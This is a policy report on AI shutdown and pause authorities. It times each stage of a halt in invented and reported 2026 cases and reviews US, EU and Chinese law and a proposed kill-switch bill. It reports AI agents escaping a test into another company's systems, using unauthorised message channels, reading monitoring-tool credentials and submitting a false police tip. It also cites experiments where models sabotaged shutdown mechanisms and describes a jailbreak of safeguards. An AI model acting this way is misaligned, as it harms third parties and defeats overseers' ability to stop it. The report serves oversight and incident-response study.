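# Designing AI shutdown and pause authorities that work in a crisis lasting days

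## What halting an AI model involves and why days matter

In AI governance, a halt is any ordered stop of an AI model or of the computation that produces one. A halt authority is the legal or contractual power to order that stop, together with the office that holds it, such as a cabinet secretary or a company's head of security. Such powers became a practical matter in 2026. In June, a US government order led the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. In July, agents belonging to OpenAI, another developer, broke out of a test and into another company's systems. (Agents are models connected to tools such as a web browser, so that they can act as well as answer.) Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that neither stop rested on law written for AI. Perez also objects to "kill switch", the usual phrase in public debate, because a switch is a device, while stopping is something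 institutions do. Somebody has to notice the danger, have the right to act, and reach the people who can carry out the order.

### What there is to stop

A model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. During a training run, large numbers of specialised chips adjust the weights over weeks or months, and the developer saves the state of the work at intervals as checkpoints. (Some policy papers use "checkpoint" to mean an approval gate between stages of development.) A developer that stops a training run loses the computation done since the last checkpoint and can later resume from there, though idle chips and a late release cost money.

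Stopping a training run does not delete the checkpoints it has already saved, and each of them can be run as a model. A model can also act while it is being trained. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts tasks, and the process strengthens whatever earned a high score. The model may run code and use networks during these attempts. For that reason, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work.

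Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or to act. Most users get it through hosted access, where their requests go to servers that the company controls and the weights stay on those servers. The company stops inference by making the servers stop answering. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on how easy this can be at a single site: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought that doing the same globally would be almost impossible.

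Even at one site, pulling the cable does not stop everything. A model that "sends an email" only produces a request to send it, and a separate program, often on another firm's servers, sends it. Perez notes that if the company stops the model, that program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If someone shuts down the program instead, the model keeps serving everyone else. Neither step recalls messages already sent or reverses payments already made.

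A halt order has to specify whether it covers training, inference or both. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities, because a ban on training does little once a dangerous model exists. They consider a model that runs only in data centres relatively straightforward to shut down, but are unsure whether one that has spread across personal computers can be shut down at all. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are much closer to the second case from the start. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), running such models at scale still takes specialised chips, mostly in large clusters, which a government can find. Finding clusters helps a government stop large numbers of copies, but is much less help against one determined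 person running a single copy.

### From throttling to shutdown

Throttling reduces a model's speed, number of users or computing power without stopping it. In a pause, the model stops but its weights and data are kept, and whoever orders the pause intends to lift it. A shutdown stops the model from running at all until someone decides to restart it, and there may be no plan for making that decision.

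Companies already have graded measures for restricting hosted services. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy ranges from throttling to suspension to termination. But most of the actions that survey found in vendors' documentation either enforce rules on customers or retire an old model with advance notice. Neither is much use as a template for stopping a widely used system that has itself become the danger.

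OpenAI's response to the July 2026 intrusion better shows what a pause involves. Immediately after the intrusion, the company paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Restarting then took many separate decisions, as staff went through the workloads one at a time, letting some resume under new controls and altering others first. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. The largest planned run was delayed until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), more than five weeks after the company disclosed the intrusion. An outside authority would start with far less knowledge of what was running where than OpenAI had of its own systems.

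### Five intervals

Loss of control means that human oversight no longer constrains what an AI system does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the handling of such an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery. This report divides an ordered halt into five slightly different stages, because the order must be lawful and must reach someone. Detection lasts until the people who could act know what is happening and which model is causing it. Decision lasts until whoever holds the power to order a halt decides to use it. The lawful order stage covers drafting, signing and delivering the order. Execution lasts until the model has stopped and someone has checked that it has. Review or restart lasts until someone confirms, narrows or lifts the halt.

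An invented case shows how the first four add up. At 09:00 on a Monday, agents running on a hosted model begin collecting passwords from the firms that supply a country's hospitals. By 09:00 the following Monday, 168 hours later, they will be able to lock those firms out of their own systems. The government's lawyers drafted the order months ago, so signing and delivering it takes an hour.

| Interval | What happens | Hours | Clock at the end |
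|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A supplier notices the intrusion on Wednesday night, and its staff trace it to the model | 84 | Thursday 21:00 |
| Decision | Two agencies disagree about how serious it is, and the official who could settle the matter is travelling | 60 | Sunday 09:00 |
| Lawful order | The official signs the prepared text and sends it to the developer | 1 | Sunday 10:00 |
| Execution | The developer stops its own servers quickly, but a cloud company running a second copy does not answer until Monday | 30 | Monday 16:00 |
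| Review or restart | Begins once the halt is in force | – | – |

The total is 175 hours, so the halt takes effect seven hours late. Halving the time for the order would save only thirty minutes. If the supplier had traced the source a day sooner, the halt would have taken effect at 16:00 on Sunday, with seventeen hours to spare. The total assumes that each step waits for the one before, but some steps could overlap. Lawyers can start drafting while agencies are still arguing, and someone can wake the cloud company's engineers before anything is signed.

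The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, suggests that the long first interval is realistic. The attack lasted four and a half days, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing where it came from, and Perez records that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Even an official with unlimited power over OpenAI would have had no evident reason to call the company during the attack. However, some of the time was lost at the decision stage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's own technical review, reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

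OpenAI has since set a target of raising an alert within thirty minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have thirty minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. These targets are demanding, but they apply only after detection, so they don't limit how long a problem can run before the system detects it.

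Some of the remaining delay comes from looking up information. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list what an authority must find out for an order to work: where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. Getting the phone number of a cloud company's duty engineer before a crisis takes almost no effort, but in the invented case, not having it may have added most of a day to the delay.

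In a crisis lasting days, people have time to intervene, but courts and agencies do not have time to build the kind of record on which they usually act. Perez finds this weakness across existing law. Slower harms leave time for investigations and lawsuits. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could move faster than human decisions, and only measures set up beforehand will work against those.

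### When the institutions are in trouble as well

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 of "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" facing risks that would compound quickly, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He was describing normal conditions. Responding is harder in an institutional crisis because the bodies that should act are themselves impaired. The office that holds the power may be vacant, or its new occupant may not yet know which deputies can sign. Two departments may each claim the decision, or each hope the other will make it. Emergencies can also begin outside office hours. The June letter to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious the underlying flaw was.

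Agencies can disagree in this way in good faith. One may have intelligence reports and another laboratory test results, and each can reasonably doubt a conclusion based on evidence it has not seen. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when a stop is warranted, and Hall adds that this might be before they have all the information. In the invented case, this decision took 60 of the 175 hours, and engineers could not have shortened it.

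Leaks shorten the time available to carry out a halt. Once people hear that a halt is coming, customers rush to finish or copy their work, and anyone misusing the model learns roughly how long they have left. AI agents with web access could also come across the news.

A halt also costs a company revenue and may give its rivals a lead. Vermeer thinks the incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its control over them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's concern about a single developer pausing alone. The same article reports that OpenAI was voluntarily slowing the release of one of its own models, so commercial pressure evidently does not decide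 every case. It does make it unwise to rely only on a company's own willingness to stop.

### Wrongful halts and missed halts

A wrongful halt stops a model that was safe enough to run, and a missed halt is a failure to stop one that was not. Perez illustrates both errors with the emergency stop button beside an escalator. Making the button easier to find makes it easier to press, whether or not there is a good reason to. In February 2026 a man fell and was caught in an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once worried about the opposite error. It did not publicise its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone.

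AI halts have the same difficulty because dangerous and harmless models can look alike in the early evidence. Suppose that five of 100 alarms are real. An authority that halts on every alarm catches all five but also imposes 95 wrongful halts. Requiring a second agency to agree might cut the wrongful halts to ten. But if that agency doubts two of the real alarms or reaches them too late, those two become missed halts. Requiring stronger proof or giving the company a hearing first involves the same tradeoff, since all these safeguards protect against wrongful halts but take hours.

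Perez used two language models to code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. This is good evidence that missed halts are common, but it doesn't show whether they deserve more worry than needless halts, or where to set the threshold for halting a system. The incidents come from a database of harms, which would have no entry for a halt that prevented harm entirely and would seldom have one for a needless halt.

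Better evidence and less disruptive halts can each reduce one error without adding as much harm from the other. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led effort to build very capable AI, would let any member of staff trigger a first halt and would require more senior approval the longer it lasted. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule puts the burden on whoever wants to keep running, and the company has warned users that its safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* suggests moving users temporarily to a weaker, safer model so that they still have something to use during a halt. How much this helps depends on whether the weaker model can do the work, and it may well not be able to for the most demanding uses.

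### Markets, medicines and continuity of government

Few AI halts have been ordered, so designers have to draw on other fields. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, and their history shows how a rule fixed in advance works in a panic. Gruetzemacher thinks such devices suit accidental losses of control, which end once someone breaks the links between systems, but suit adversarial ones badly, because the system adapts to the response. An exchange also stops trading on its own premises, while a copied model can keep running elsewhere. Drug regulators have long experience of withdrawing products on early, uncertain reports of harm while patients still depend on them. But drugs do not replicate as models can, and doctors can often move patients to another treatment one by one, whereas every business using a hosted model may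 lose it in the same minute. Continuity-of-government planning deals with missing officials by settling beforehand who acts in their place. However, its purpose is to keep functions going, and it was built largely around disasters that nobody would dispute, whereas officials in an AI crisis may be arguing about whether there is a disaster at all.

None of these fields has had to stop something that might work against being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Those situations were contrived. In a benchmark of realistic, benign situations, the comparable rate was about 16 per cent, and nobody has a figure for ordinary use. Perez concludes that, whatever the exact rate, a stop has to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

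## What happened when AI models had to be stopped in 2026

Public dates and times from the June stoppage at Anthropic and the July stoppage at OpenAI are enough to measure most of the five intervals.

### From release to takedown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Fable is a version of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations. Fable has the same underlying capabilities, but with extra safeguards against use for hacking. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government did not object.

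By Thursday, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. They reported that it gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. The government learned of the flaw almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

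Axios reports a slightly different version, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening and the next morning. Amazon has confirmed neither version, saying only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours* adds that outsiders don't know whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, since a source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model. If the government asked for the tests, it had at least the beginnings of a detection system, but if it heard about the flaw only because an executive happened to be on the phone, it was lucky.

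On Friday 12 June, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to Anthropic's side, the demand came in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, with a 90-minute deadline. The models were still running when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Herrera and Nolan, citing a copy that Bloomberg obtained, report that Anthropic needed government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

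Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models. But the export rules that Lutnick invoked treat giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a model as an export, though lawyers dispute how well those rules fit hosted models. Anthropic could not effectively check its users' nationality, and the rules also covered its own foreign employees, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models and kept its others running. Any order that divides users by something the company cannot check is likely to become a total halt. Officials may not have minded, since a few hours earlier they had asked for both models to come down entirely.

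### What the two sides dispute

One disagreement is about how much notice Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable, without success. A source at Anthropic said the 1 p.m. caller spoke of a "national security threat" and gave no details, and a source told Fortune (2026) that the company had not heard of such a threat before. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That fits the official's version somewhat better, although the requests could have come in the calls after 1 p.m.

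These accounts all rely on unnamed people, and the letter does not seem to settle the matter. Anthropic says Lutnick gave no specifics of the government's concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that the government had not published the order. Even a short dated message from officials when they first asked for a withdrawal would have resolved most of the dispute.

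The other disagreement is about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as narrow, amounting to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. She got the report from Anthropic, but hers is still the closest to an outside opinion on it. The public evidence about what Amazon found favours Anthropic's account.

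The government's better argument concerns the model underneath Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so anyone who got past the safeguards would have what the company had chosen to withhold. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did should go through the administration first so that the government could harden its own systems. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

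Anthropic answers that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. It concedes that somebody will probably find one eventually. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about what justifies a recall. Anthropic would wait for a broad bypass or evidence of harm, and relies on monitoring to catch attacks in the meantime. The officials thought a partial bypass was reason enough to recall a model this capable. Anthropic says that applying their standard across the industry would stop practically every new release, because every safeguard in use has some narrow bypass. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded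 in technical facts".

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. By then, Anthropic had told officials it was giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, and a spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations with Anthropic. If the Post is right, officials were already close to a decision when Jassy called, which would help explain how the Commerce Department produced a letter within about four hours of the demand.

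### Eighteen days to restart

Both sides treated the halt as temporary. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved", and Anthropic said it was working to restore access. By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks, which had ended without a result by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts believe no developer can currently build such safeguards, and an authority that requires them before a restart has in effect ordered an indefinite halt.

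The government eventually accepted less than it had wanted. On 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter to Anthropic and allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. Bove says this covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, whereas *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions only government organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

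Fable came back with new safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* describes the change as a single filter against one technique for finding vulnerabilities. Within days, some users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and ordinary coding work, and Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. The company also agreed to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

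Such a small technical change was enough, which suggests that a filter could have replaced the halt from the start. But nobody has said how long the filter took to build and test, and 90 minutes would hardly have been enough. In the negotiation, the officials may also have cared more about early access to future models than about the filter. Either way, a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable for eighteen days, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the halt was wrongful.

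### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Hugging Face's technical timeline covers some 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure from Saturday onwards, which was only about two and a half of the four and a half days usually given for the attack.

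OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public account that Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack on their own servers, using AI tools to distinguish it from routine activity. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this took two days from detection. If so, the company noticed the attack within about half a day and spent the next two days getting the agents out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't give the hour of detection, but it says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal summons someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some of that weekend passed between the first signal and the first response.

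The investigators first gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. An authority that halted several hosted models at once during a cyberattack might also leave defenders unable to use those models. It would do well to find out beforehand what defenders could use instead.

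Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own platform. At OpenAI they carried on for another six days and turned to the company's internal systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after five in the morning in California. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Perez's advice to keep the means of stopping an agent out of its reach evidently applies to monitoring tools too.

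On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators connected their alert with the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Accounts differ on when the two companies first spoke. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays reporting by Reuters, cites four people, including a Hugging Face co-founder, who put the first contact on 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that its reporting contained inaccuracies but did not say which.

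Stopping the models completely took much longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the family of research models involved was shut down and the models' weights were locked away. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model that had led the attack and to models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic and had only just been identified by staff. Ten days passed between stopping the first run and stopping the last copy, even though OpenAI needed nobody's permission and was dealing with its own research systems. A developer that kept a current list of every checkpoint in use could presumably do this faster.

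### The earlier chances

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem long before. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unauthorised channel, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the same kind of activity in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service. The responders took the service offline, repaired it, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know what the message channel meant, although colleagues had watched agents use it six weeks earlier.

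According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system the company now uses, which reads a model's written reasoning as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring of these kinds of behaviour with hindsight. The estimate also assumes that whoever answered the alert would have stopped the test, which the staff on call on 27 June did not do. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

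The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the break-in at Hugging Face also began on one. Nothing public shows that thin staffing slowed OpenAI down.

Much of this history comes from OpenAI alone, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period excludes the missed signs of May and June and the ten days of stopping.

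Government played almost no part while these events were happening. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and, according to Reuters, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment, and no public account mentions an official order to stop anything. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. Axios reported that in late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents.

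### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure concerns much smaller events and is useful mainly as evidence on detection. The company reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on real websites, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

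In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident, but the delay appears to have been longer. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, 81 days after the event. It is unclear when Anthropic noticed the false tip, so we can't tell how much of that time it spent detecting the problem and how much deciding what to do about it.

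Anthropic was also slow to detect three more serious incidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the company disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during testing. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic said the earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic already had the test transcripts but began reviewing them only on 23 July, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. The false tip was five days old when that review began, although the review may not have covered that kind of task.

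### The cases against the five intervals

In June, the takedown came less than two days after Jassy's call. Officials moved that fast partly by skipping what Anthropic says a halt needs, such as a clear standard and evidence that the company can examine. Nobody had settled what would count as a fix when Lutnick signed the letter, so negotiating that afterward used up some of the time saved.

In the July case, OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face, but about eight weeks after its own staff first saw something wrong. The longer figure is the right measure of detection time for a company designing its internal alarms. For an outside authority, detection time starts with the break-in, because it would have had no access to what OpenAI's staff saw in May.

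All of these cases are public because somebody eventually noticed them and told others. Any incidents that nobody has found yet will have even longer detection times, so the figures below probably make the companies look faster at detecting incidents than they are.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About two days from release until officials heard of the flaw | Eight days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert, or about eight weeks from the first sighting | Up to 81 days, including the delay in telling the police |
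| Decision | About a day, from Jassy's call to the 1 p.m. demand | At most 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert | Unknown |
| Lawful order | 4 hours 21 minutes from the demand to the letter | None needed | None needed |
| Execution | About 4 hours 40 minutes | Four days for most of the model family, ten for the last checkpoint | Unknown |
| Review or restart | 18 days until the controls ended | Research models still locked away and largest planned training run still on hold on 26 August | Live web access for internal evaluations still off at the October disclosure |
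| Longest interval | Review or restart | Detection if counted from May; restart if counted from the break-in | Probably detection |
| Still unknown | What evidence officials had; when they first asked for a withdrawal; how long the switch-off itself took | When Hugging Face first noticed; why on-call staff let the test run on 27 June | When Anthropic noticed; when it cut off web access |

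## Laws in force and laws proposed for ordering a halt

Congress has never passed a law for halting an AI model, so the June order against Anthropic had to rely on a law written for another purpose. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the older US statutes that officials might use. Its short answer is that they do not add up to a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models. Halting one model is much easier than licensing all of them, and a few of these statutes could be used to do it, but what they allow officials to stop tends to differ slightly from what needs to be stopped.

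### Export controls

The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, at least to some countries. It can also write to a single company to require a licence for a particular transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The company need not have done anything wrong, and the requirement applies as soon as it receives notice. Under several of the rules, an official can give the notice orally, provided a signed letter follows within two working days.

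This power is attractive in a crisis lasting days because it already exists, one department can use it, and no court has to approve it first. Howard Lutnick's June letter had much the same effect, although Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter simply an export control directive. The law firm describes it as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

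The power fitted the case badly because export law regulates who receives a technology, while the officials were worried about what anyone might do with it. An American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one. A developer able to check its users' nationality could have obeyed the order and still served its American customers, including attackers.

The order also created work for companies the government had never contacted. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to search their products for the suspended models, since an internal tool or automated agent might call one without anyone logging in. They also needed to check whether an outside provider could still route requests to a suspended model.

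Export controls generally do not cover software that anyone can obtain without restriction, so a letter sent after an open-weight model is released would come too late. The rules also give the department little power over American staff training a model inside the United States, though a letter barring a developer's foreign employees from the work might slow a training run badly.

### The Defense Production Act

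The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. It gives the president wide powers over industry in the name of "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly broadened. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put certain contracts ahead of all others. *Existing Authorities* describes two ways to use these powers against a dangerous model. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its conditions, or it could order a developer to put other work first. Either might deprive a training run of computing power without any official ordering it to stop.

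The memo calls this an unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. No administration has used the power to allocate since the end of the Cold War. The Act is meant for getting things made, as when officials used the priority power for masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a developer ordered to make less of something would have a good argument in court. An order would not have to wait for the president's signature, though, because presidents have already delegated these powers to six federal agencies.

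The Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. The memo suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause training together, which would help with Anthropic's worry about one developer pausing alone. The companies would need to have negotiated the terms beforehand, so this part of the Act may be more useful before a crisis than during one.

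Emergency statutes can expire. Congress last renewed most of this one in 2019, through September 2025, according to the memo, so any plan that relies on it has to track later renewals. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit some of the Act's powers to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies that the government has formally declared. If it passed, officials might have to get an emergency declared before using those powers on an AI model, even if they were still debating whether the situation was an emergency.

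### Europe and China

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026. It would normally take other steps before making a request. It can demand documents under Article 91 and, after consulting a board of national representatives, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

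The Act sets no timetable for these steps. It gives providers a right to be heard, taken from EU product law, which normally allows them at least ten working days to respond. Officials can skip the hearing if a measure is urgent, but a provider would probably dispute the urgency as well as the measure itself. The Act also does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to use it on a training run, or on an intrusion like the one in July, which began in a developer's own tests.

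China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. The suspension is a penalty for breaking rules, but a model can become dangerous even if its provider has broken none. The country's Cybersecurity Law has an emergency clause that lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region. Its drafters did not have AI models in mind, and using the clause against one would cut off users in that region but leave the model running.

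### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create a purpose-built American authority to order a halt. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced it on 23 July in Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill's text is dated 13 July, so it was not drafted in response to that disclosure.

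It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The phrase "such technology" could mean a particular model or a company's AI products in general. If it means a particular model, the law would not cover any new model until at least the following January, by which time the developer may have replaced it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, so that model earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means AI products in general, the law would cover the large developers from the start. On either reading, it would not cover a start-up with a powerful model and no sales, and it probably would not cover a model that a company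 keeps for its own use. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle which meaning applies, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated scheme that starts with throttling or disabling a single capability. The scheme could include moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

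Under this bill, the Secretary could order a halt through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but could act without their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of a "covered incident". The company would then have to preserve the model's weights, so even a shutdown would be reversible. It would also have to preserve operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify the halt, by on-site inspection if necessary.

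Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

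Only the second requires that someone has been harmed. The last is very broad, since a customer service agent that pursued a trivial goal of its own would seem to meet the definition. Much of the protection against wrongful halts therefore depends on the word "proportionate" and on officials' judgment.

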